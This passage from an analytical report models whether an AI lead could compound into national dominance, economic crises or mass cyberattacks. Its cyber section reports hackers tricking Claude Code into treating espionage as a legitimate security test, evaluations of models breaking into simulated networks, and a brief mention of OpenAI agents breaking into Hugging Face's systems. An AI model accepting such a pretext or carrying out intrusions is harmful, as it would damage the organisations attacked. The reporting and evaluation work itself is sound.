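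Sytsma illustrates these possibilities by assigning numbers to several imagined futures. When λ_x and λ_z are equal and hardware is plentiful, a lead eventually grows or shrinks at a yearly rate of λ + √(β × ρ). In the "scaling wall" future, where AI progress stalls and copying is easy, the rate is −0.25 + √(0.05 × 0.1), or about −0.18, so the gap halves roughly every four years. In the "development flywheel" future, the rate is −0.2 + √(0.9 × 0.9), or +0.70, and the gap doubles in about a year. The table gives the rates that his numbers imply with and without a hardware shortage.

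| Future | λ_x | λ_z and λ_h | β | ρ | μ | Yearly rate, hardware plentiful | Yearly rate, hardware short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.70 | +0.15 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.14 | +0.20 |

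The gaps are measured in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between the two countries squares. A leader with 1.5 times its rival's income would have 2.25 times after one doubling, about 5 times after two and nearly 26 times after three. Three doublings would take about three years at the flywheel's full speed, but more than 13 once hardware ran short, and a rival would be unlikely to do nothing for that long.

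In the "stable gap" case, the lead holds steady only because hardware is scarce. With enough chips, the same economy's lead would double about every five years. With too few, the lead would shrink, but so slowly that half of it would remain after 30 years. A policy that relieved a shortage of chips and power could therefore change whether a country's lead grows, holds steady or shrinks, even if its AI got no better.

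### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and the speed of investment separately. Between 20 and 24 per cent of the runs converged. Depending on the settings, between 39 and 62 per cent reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

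The remaining runs met the mathematical condition for divergence, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer, a gap many governments would hardly call decisive.

A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common but left the share of converging runs almost unchanged. This was inevitable because, in equations of this kind, the feedback determines whether a gap grows, and the head start determines only how large the gap is when the feedback begins to dominate. An eight-month American lead would therefore fade unless the feedback were strong enough to widen it, in which case the lead would matter a great deal.

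Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware and only two by the flywheel alone. Flywheels usually hit a hardware shortage before the gap reached 100-fold, and reinvestment then became the main driver.

These shares depend on the parameter values Sytsma chose to sample, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive, so technology reinforced itself in about 62.5 per cent of the runs. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the rest. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a one-in-ten chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would expect the 100-fold gap in about 13 per cent of cases instead of about half. The result therefore depends mostly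 on whether AI can speed up its own development, which is an input to the simulations and not something they can test.

The upper limit of 0.50 rests on guesses. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would count towards the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed would never spread to the follower. He had no historical evidence for β and ρ and used the full range from 0 to 1 for both.

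### Assumptions that favour the leader

The rates also stay constant however wide the gap becomes. If a leader's technology started out twice as good as its rival's and λ_x were 0.50, it would be more than 10⁴⁴ times as good after ten years, which is not a meaningful figure. In reality, research would run into physical limits, and the follower would have more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge and the rest would level off at a large but finite gap.

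In all of his random draws, the leader also starts ahead or level in technology, deployment and hardware. This does not match the United States and China, since the United States has better models and far more chips, while China has more AI users and a growing advantage in energy. If one country leads in technology and the other in deployment, the loops initially benefit different countries.

The equations measure output per person, but China has more than four times as many working-age people as the United States. A 100-fold American lead per person would therefore be about a 23-fold lead in total output, while a fivefold Chinese lead per person would give China 22 times America's total. Total output matters more than output per person for buying weapons or influence, so the same feedback would be more dangerous to the United States than to China.

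Perfect substitution between human and machine labour is also a strong assumption. It means that a shortage of human workers never limits how much useful work extra AI workers can do. In an appendix, Sytsma lets humans remain partly necessary and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing and size would change. He also assumes that the AI does what its owners want. His model does not cover a leader that loses control of its systems or whose society breaks down under mass unemployment.

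### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The harsher of his two strategies, "full-stack denial", combines tight limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures against its supply chains and construction. Where technology reinforced itself, this strategy prevented the 100-fold gap in only 3 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on how forcefully the follower acted. Where it did not, the strategy worked in 30 to 93 per cent.

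A milder strategy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets did much worse. It worked in fewer than 1 per cent of the self-reinforcing cases and in 10 to 19 per cent of the others.

The contrast arises because denial lowers λ_x by only 0.04 at medium strength and 0.06 at full strength. If λ_x was 0.30, it is still at least 0.24 afterwards, and the technology gap continues to reinforce itself. Sytsma chose the size of these reductions, so his result shows that small reductions do not stop a strongly self-reinforcing gap, but not that larger reductions are impossible. The figures for the other group also come from only about 80 runs.

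Acting sooner helps the country that is behind. Strong denial that began while the gap was still small averted about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases, and Sytsma warns that a follower who waits for proof may act too late. He does not recommend any particular policy, but the finding could make the race more dangerous because it gives the follower a reason to strike at its rival's economy before anyone can tell whether the lead will grow.

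In these simulations, the follower denies technology to the leader. On present evidence, that would mean China withholding gallium or rare earths from the United States. The simulations do not test the opposite case of a leader holding back a follower, as with American controls on chips.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma models only two economies, which do not trade with each other. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), researcher Tom Davidson includes other countries and asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

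Economies have lately grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3 per cent, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects growth to become faster than exponential once machines can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then use its output to make more machine workers, which would produce more output. He represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its size.

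Suppose one economy has a size of 30 and initially grows at 3 per cent a year, while another has a size of 20 and initially grows at 2 per cent. Under this equation, they would reach 300 and 50 after 30 years. The larger economy's output would go from 1.5 times its rival's to six times, even though both had the same technology throughout. About three years later, the larger economy's output would approach infinity, so the equation can describe only a limited period. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he called explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and noted that growth of 30 per cent a year had no precedent.

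Trade raises the share of world output a country needs for its lead to compound. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share above that level, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would lift the US share from 25 to about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

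However, no country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and an isolated America would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country whose economy was doubling every year might accept that, or use the threat of a break to get better terms of trade.

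He finds it harder to answer the objection that rivals would copy the leader. An American AI company would earn most by selling its systems to people who already have factories. Its AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German plants, and Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge to make more. Several American companies would compete for that business. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

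Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version of that effort is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. However, the Council of Economic Advisers says the US administration seeks "global dominance through technology exports". These exports may benefit American companies, but in Davidson's analysis they would erode the American lead.

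Some readers thought Davidson had conceded too much. In a discussion of his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that rivals could not copy most of a superintelligence's designs because no human would understand them. He also expected a leader with a six-month advantage to use it to slow its rivals down. Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI too, bought from the leader or developed soon afterwards. If so, they would not need humans to understand the designs.

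In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment questioned what an economic victory would be worth. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that he had overlooked this, but answered that a large enough economic lead would eventually bring technology that could disarm a nuclear power.

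Davidson also describes how a country might make a temporary lead last. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its share after others caught up in technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could take more than 60 per cent of the solar system.

### Why adoption may be slow

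The opposing case begins with how long people take to adopt an invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, a language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the product, and people making simple apps for themselves are the early adopters. A new model can appear overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in consequential fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit its speed. They also consider test scores a poor guide to economic effect.

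Economic history gives them some support. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), a primer published less than three months before his model, Sytsma himself suggested that today's AI might follow the pattern of electricity and the internet, whose effects took time to spread. The primer is compatible with the model, which concerns a machine that can replace any worker.

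In his equations, slow adoption means a low ρ, because better technology does little to increase its own use. In the flywheel future, with plenty of hardware, ρ would have to fall by a factor of more than 20 before the lead began to fade. If companies also learned less from adoption, so that β and ρ fell together, a factor of 4.5 each would be enough. Decades of delay in hospitals, courts and power stations could plausibly cause a drop that large, but a few years of delay in offices might not.

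Those who expect rapid growth reply that people had to reorganise their work around earlier inventions, while an AI that could do any job might just take the job. A firm that can hire a new employee can hire an artificial one without redesigning its business. That seems plausible for work that people already do remotely. It is less plausible where the law requires a human signature or the work is physical. Even a few tasks that resist automation can hold back everything else. If AI designs a bridge in an hour but the concrete still takes weeks to set, speeding up the design further will barely change when the bridge is finished.

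Slow adoption holds back both countries, so by itself it doesn't help the follower. It helps if the follower catches up in technology while the leader is still reorganising, or if the follower is better at adoption. Jeffrey Ding's theory that great powers rise by adopting new technologies widely is about the second case. In Sytsma's terms, a country with 20 per cent better technology would still produce a fifth less per person than a rival that got 50 per cent more effective labour out of its AI.

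The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the United States and China currently lead in frontier models but will not necessarily gain the most from them, since labour markets, public finances and society's readiness for change matter as much. Jackson thinks even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive one.

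## How a lead could destabilise economies

An economy is destabilised when it loses jobs, export earnings, tax revenue or credit too suddenly to adjust. A country can fall behind its rivals for decades without such a crisis, while its people keep getting richer, though more slowly than people elsewhere. Workers normally find new jobs, a falling currency makes exports cheaper, and governments borrow to get through bad years. But the first two adjustments take time, and governments can borrow only if lenders are willing. A small, fast loss can therefore do more harm than a large, slow one, and it can harm the leader in AI as well as the follower.

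### Falling behind without a crisis

Most modelling of AI's effects across countries describes relative decline. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, used a multi-sector model of the world economy and found that AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and wider access to AI would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

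RIETI, a Japanese research institute, has published ten-year estimates that appear to come from the same model. In the more optimistic scenario, AI raises output by 5.4 per cent in the United States, by 3.0 to 3.5 per cent in emerging markets and by 2.7 per cent in low-income countries. The United States pulls ahead of the poorest countries by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is too slow to cause a crisis. But the scenario assumes that nobody restricts access to AI and that AI raises the world's productivity by only 2.4 per cent in ten years, so it does not cover a leader that withholds its technology or an AI that replaces most workers.

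The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* also warns of growing inequality between countries. It reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. Yet two in three people use it in some rich countries, compared with about one in 20 in many poor ones. A country where few people use AI can gain less from it, but can still lose export customers who use AI themselves.

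### Lost exports and lost taxes

Suppose an American insurer pays a company in Manila to answer its phone calls. When an AI system can answer them for much less, the insurer cancels the contract. The Filipino staff lose their wages, and their government loses the tax on those wages and on what the staff would have bought. The insurer now pays an AI company, which probably pays most of its tax in the United States.

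Cheap AI labour would hurt countries that sell office work abroad, such as India and the Philippines, before it hurt China, whose exports are mostly goods. China would become vulnerable later, if cheap robots let its customers make those goods at home. The leading country would also lose taxes on wages, but it could tax the AI companies' profits instead. Negele and colleagues point out that governments might deliberately slow automation to protect jobs and tax revenue. That would not help the Philippines much, because its government cannot stop an American insurer from automating.

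The same loss of exports can lead to either slow growth or a crisis, as an example with invented figures shows. A country produces 100 units a year and normally grows by 4 per cent a year. It earns 10 units a year from service exports, collects a fifth of output in taxes, and borrows 2 units a year from abroad. Its government owes 40 units in dollars at 5 per cent interest. Over two years, foreign customers switch to AI, and service exports fall to 5 units.

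If each unit of lost exports costs the economy another half-unit because people without jobs spend less, output is 7.5 units lower than it would have been. It reaches about 101 units instead of 108, so the economy hardly grows for two years, and the government collects 1.5 units less in tax than it expected. If households also buy 2 units less from abroad, the country needs to borrow 5 units a year instead of 2.

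If foreigners lend the money, the country has time to adjust. Its currency falls gradually, its hotels and manufactured goods become cheaper for foreigners, and some of the unemployed find work in tourism and manufacturing. People are poorer than they expected, but the banks and the government keep functioning.

If foreigners refuse to lend, the country must immediately cut another 5 units of imports, including fuel and machine parts that its factories need. If its currency loses a third of its value, its dollar debt grows from 40 to 60 units in its own money, and the yearly interest rises from 2 units to 3. The extra interest and the lost taxes leave the government 2.5 units short each year, just when the unemployed need help.

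The country could avoid much of the original loss by using AI itself. A Manila call centre might keep its contract with fewer staff by automating its own work, and an open-weight model would let it do so without paying the leader for access. Countries that buy services would also gain from lower prices.

### Money moving to the leader

If investors expect a few American AI companies to earn a large share of the world's future profits, they might refuse to lend to other countries and will sell other assets to buy shares in those companies. When they sell Indian or South African assets, they exchange rupees or rand for dollars, which weakens the rupee and the rand. The central banks of these countries can raise interest rates to keep money from leaving, but this makes mortgages and business loans more expensive during a slump.

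Third countries with large dollar debts would suffer most. China is better protected because it restricts how much money people can take out of the country and holds large foreign reserves. American exporters would also lose, since a more expensive dollar makes their goods harder to sell abroad.

AI investment is already very unequal. The Council of Economic Advisers puts private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 at more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union. Europe's slow economic growth over this period does not amount to a flight of capital caused by AI.

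The IMF paper also gives a reason to expect smaller currency movements. When a country's exporters become more productive, wages usually rise throughout its economy, which makes haircuts and other local services more expensive and the currency more valuable in real terms. Economists call this the Balassa-Samuelson effect. Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to have a large impact on services that do not cross borders, which would push the prices of those services down. Exchange rates might then play a smaller role than usual in the adjustment between countries. However, this argument covers only the effects of productivity, and investors can move their money years before productivity changes.

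### Job losses at home

The leading country will probably use the best AI first, so rapid job losses could begin there. If firms replaced workers faster than new jobs appeared, households would spend less and miss loan repayments. Banks would then lend less, and the government would have to pay more benefits out of lower tax revenue. The owners of AI would become richer, but wealthy people spend a smaller share of each extra dollar, so their spending would not fully replace the workers' lost spending.

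The Council of Economic Advisers explains that employment might rise instead through Jevons' paradox, in which more efficient use of something increases its total use. For AI to increase employment this way, it has to make workers more productive, the savings have to lower prices, and demand has to grow faster than the labour needed per product falls. The council thinks this may be happening with radiologists, whom some people once expected AI to replace and whose employment is now historically high. But the paradox depends on AI needing human colleagues, and the council accepts that AI could be an exception if it learned to work as independently as people do.

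American payroll records offer the most detailed evidence so far of AI's effect on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms until June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

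Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 per cent since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

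Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. David Deming of Harvard told the broadcaster OPB that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he thinks remote work is a better explanation. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Employ America, a research group, notes that graduates' prospects were worsening years before firms widely adopted AI. Only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using it in September 2023.

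The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is good evidence that something other than AI has weakened the job market for young people generally. It is weaker evidence against AI as a cause of the 19 per cent gap, which is between exposed and less exposed jobs within one age group. AI could have made a general slowdown worse in some occupations.

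Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they account for remote work and interest rates or leave out technology firms, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the gap as an early indicator and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain and America.

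Even if AI caused the entire gap, the damage so far would be small by the standards of an economic crisis. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 per cent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) lists 5.6 per cent unemployment among recent American graduates in the second quarter of 2026. It also lists a survey in which employers planned to hire 5.6 per cent more graduates in spring, after planning cuts the previous autumn. In the euro area, youth unemployment was 15.1 per cent early in 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average. The European Central Bank does not think there is enough evidence yet to blame AI.

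### Withheld models, chips and minerals

A country that supplies AI to others could threaten to cut them off. Negele and colleagues call such suppliers and their customers "AGI-makers and AGI-takers". The threat would become stronger as the takers' economies came to rely on the AI. A bank that had replaced its claims department with AI, for example, might need months to hire and train people again. If every bank in the country used the same supplier, they would all be looking for staff at once.

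A government has already withheld access to AI models once, though not to coerce another country. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

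The US order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's top models was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). For years, the controls had applied to chips and the tools for making them, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Customers who can no longer buy chips can keep using the ones they have, but they can lose access to a model that runs on someone else's computers the same day.

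The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regain access to Mythos 5 in late June and let Fable 5 return worldwide at the end of the month, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

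The suspension probably did little economic damage. It lasted less than three weeks, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors. Companies whose software called the two models automatically had more to fix, and National Law Review warned them to check for hidden connections. A longer suspension would do far more harm if customers depended on a model with no close substitute. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off within hours, and that American organisations might regain access first.

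Europe would be more vulnerable than China to a long suspension of American AI services. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe has only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Chinese models are about as far behind, but China has more computing power to run them. Poorer countries with no AI industry would have to find another foreign supplier.

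Each use of this power would give foreign customers a reason to depend less on American AI. They could run open-weight models, many of them Chinese, on their own computers, where no government can switch them off. If the American government withheld AI often enough, it might drive customers to China. In his report for CNAS, Stokes advises Washington to offer other countries AGI without unnecessary limits on their sovereign choices, and to help soften its social effects abroad as well as at home.

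Followers can also withhold supplies. A Chinese embargo on gallium or rare earths could cause shortages for manufacturers in Japan or Germany as well as in the United States. But its effect would take longer to appear, because factories hold stocks and can look for other suppliers, so an embargo would be more useful in a long dispute than as a sudden shock.

### If the investment boom collapses

The country in the lead could suffer an economic crisis even if nobody attacked it and few people lost their jobs to AI. The biggest American cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and, according to Bove, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. These sums make sense only if AI companies eventually earn enormous profits.

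Growth could suffer as soon as AI spending stopped rising. AI investment added to American growth in early 2025 because companies increased their spending. If spending had stayed at the same high level, it would have added nothing to growth, and if it had fallen, it would have reduced growth. Computing equipment and software of all kinds make up a quarter of American investment, so a sharp fall in spending on them would affect the whole economy. The Council of Economic Advisers acknowledges that some AI investments will lose money and that growth may be volatile in the short run, but its forecasts are about the long run.

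Negele and colleagues describe three views of the AI boom. Some people consider it a bubble built on hype. Others point to the progress of AI models and the fast-growing revenue of the companies that make them. A third group thinks a crash and rapid progress could both happen, since the internet transformed society after the dot-com bubble burst. Competition could cause a crash even while AI was succeeding. If Chinese companies offered similar models for much less, American companies would have to cut prices, which would benefit users but lose shareholders money.

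A crash would hurt American investors and lenders first, then chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea and foreigners who own American shares. Chinese companies have invested much less, so they would have less to lose. American companies might also find it harder to raise money for new data centres, which would shrink the lead in compute. Existing data centres would remain, though, and new owners could buy them cheaply.

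### Early signs

AI has not yet destabilised any national economy, as far as data to mid-2026 can show. It has also made little difference to national power so far, according to *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026). They estimate that the United States has more than five million AI processors, which in a single day could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. They write that either AI is not capable enough to turn this output into a new source of power, or people have not found the right methods. If only the methods are missing, the effects could arrive quickly once someone finds them.

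In the leading country, the first warning sign would probably be the employment gap spreading from young workers to experienced ones. Firms might also start laying people off, not just hiring fewer, or cut the pay of those who stayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have seen little of this so far, and they regularly publish indicators that would help reveal a change.

In a country that exports office work, the warning sign would be a fall in those exports together with a rise in the cost of borrowing dollars. If call centres and software firms lost customers while tourism and factory exports held steady, AI would be the likely cause, whereas a fall in all of them would more likely mean an ordinary recession.

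## Cyberattacks by many AI copies at once

Economic pressure usually takes months or years to weaken a country, but a cyberattack can shut down a port or a hospital within hours. People who expect the race to be decisive argue that powerful AI would let one country carry out thousands of such attacks at once. AI has become very good at breaking into computer networks, but it is much less certain that thousands of break-ins would disable a rival country.

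### From one hacker to thousands

Skilled hackers are scarce, and a government that wants twice as many must spend years recruiting and training them. Human hackers also need to sleep. Once an AI model can do a hacker's work, its owner can run as many equally skilled copies as the available processors allow.

The number of copies that can run at once equals the available computing capacity divided by the capacity each copy needs. The table below takes the available capacity from the rough estimate by Pruet and colleagues. The price of a test attack suggests roughly how much each copy needs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to break into a simulated network, or about $11 an hour. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, $11 would pay for about five.

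| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors in the United States | 5,000,000 | Estimate by Pruet and colleagues |
| Share that the government uses for attacks | 1% | Assumption |
| Processors per agent | 5 | Assumption, based on the test's price |
| Agents running at once | 10,000 | 50,000 ÷ 5 |
| Hours that each agent works per day | 24 | Assumption |
| Agent-hours per day | 240,000 | 10,000 × 24 |
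| Hours that a team of ten people works per day | 80 | Assumption of eight hours each |
| Equivalent human teams | 3,000 | 240,000 ÷ 80, if an agent does as much per hour as a person |

If agents got only a tenth as much done per hour as people, these 10,000 would still match 300 teams. They could make about 15,600 attempts a day like the one in the test, for about $2.6 million at the test's price per attempt. If China had a fifth of America's computing power, as it did in May 2025, it could run 2,000 agents on the same share of its processors. Those agents would match 600 teams if they got as much done per hour as people. For both countries, a shortage of worthwhile targets might limit attacks before a shortage of hackers did.

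Running more copies cannot make up for a lack of skill, however. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same simulated network, and 10,000 copies would probably have failed too, because copies of a model tend to get stuck in the same places. Extra copies help more when a model succeeds some of the time. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

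### What the tests measured

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the same test that Kimi K3 took three months later. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model averaged 16. The institute had given the models access to the network, which had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network once it had access.

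A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. An outsider who followed only new model releases would have missed this improvement, so a government could easily misjudge its rival's cyber skills.

The institute also estimates how quickly the best models are improving, based on the length of the cyber tasks they can complete 80 per cent of the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. The institute's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. From that starting point, models would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

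Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. The test is now too easy to show how fast the best models are progressing. It is also imprecise, because the institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both groups measured isolated tasks, so we can't infer from either figure how fast the ability to attack a defended country is growing.

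The institute's hardest test so far resembles a well-protected company's network more closely than its earlier tests did. The institute spent five months building the test network, called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, according to results published on 1 December 2026 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The institute gave the models only a goal, and they found routes that the designers had not planned (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

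The models had several advantages over a real attacker. The institute had disabled their safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup put them closer to the target than intended. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI watching for intruders. It was also small, used no cloud services and lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But larger budgets, better tools or a human helper could have improved the results. The institute considers these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

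OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra through its own tests. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and on 1 September it gave Astra that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own model, but the British institute's results make the rating more credible.

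In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that many agents can work together on an attack.

### A Chinese spying campaign run largely by AI

The best-known case of AI-run espionage dates from September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that hackers used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few. They tricked the model into treating the work as a legitimate security test. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

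Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups and that their targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Anthropic did not publish all of its evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution properly.

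Security researchers doubted how much of the work the AI had done. Klein himself said that people had done the hardest part, building the system around Claude. People also reviewed Claude's work before it moved to the next stage, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the techniques were standard and that the report contained none of the technical traces other organisations would need to check whether they were victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately.

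Claude also made mistakes that would matter in a war, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests these errors may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker could watch what the group did. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted the US government to notice.

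Even on the sceptics' reading, a small group did more work than it could have done alone. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people. But the need for supervision limits how many campaigns a group can run. If each of 3,000 such campaigns required five human decisions, and each decision took half an hour, about 940 people would need a full working day to make them all.

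Since then, attackers have reduced the human role. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Anthropic said people often oversaw the work rather than doing it themselves. Two months later, Google described an AI system that, once people had built it and set it up, found flaws and exploited them with no human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the targets appeared to include French media, entertainment and education websites, which are much easier to attack than a military network.

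These skills are spreading beyond governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report found that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The FBI says that criminals with little expertise have used a free AI attack tool since at least August 2026. If lone criminals can now do what only state hackers could before, the leading country's advantage has to come from better models, more computing power or better planning.

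### From many intrusions to a disabled rival

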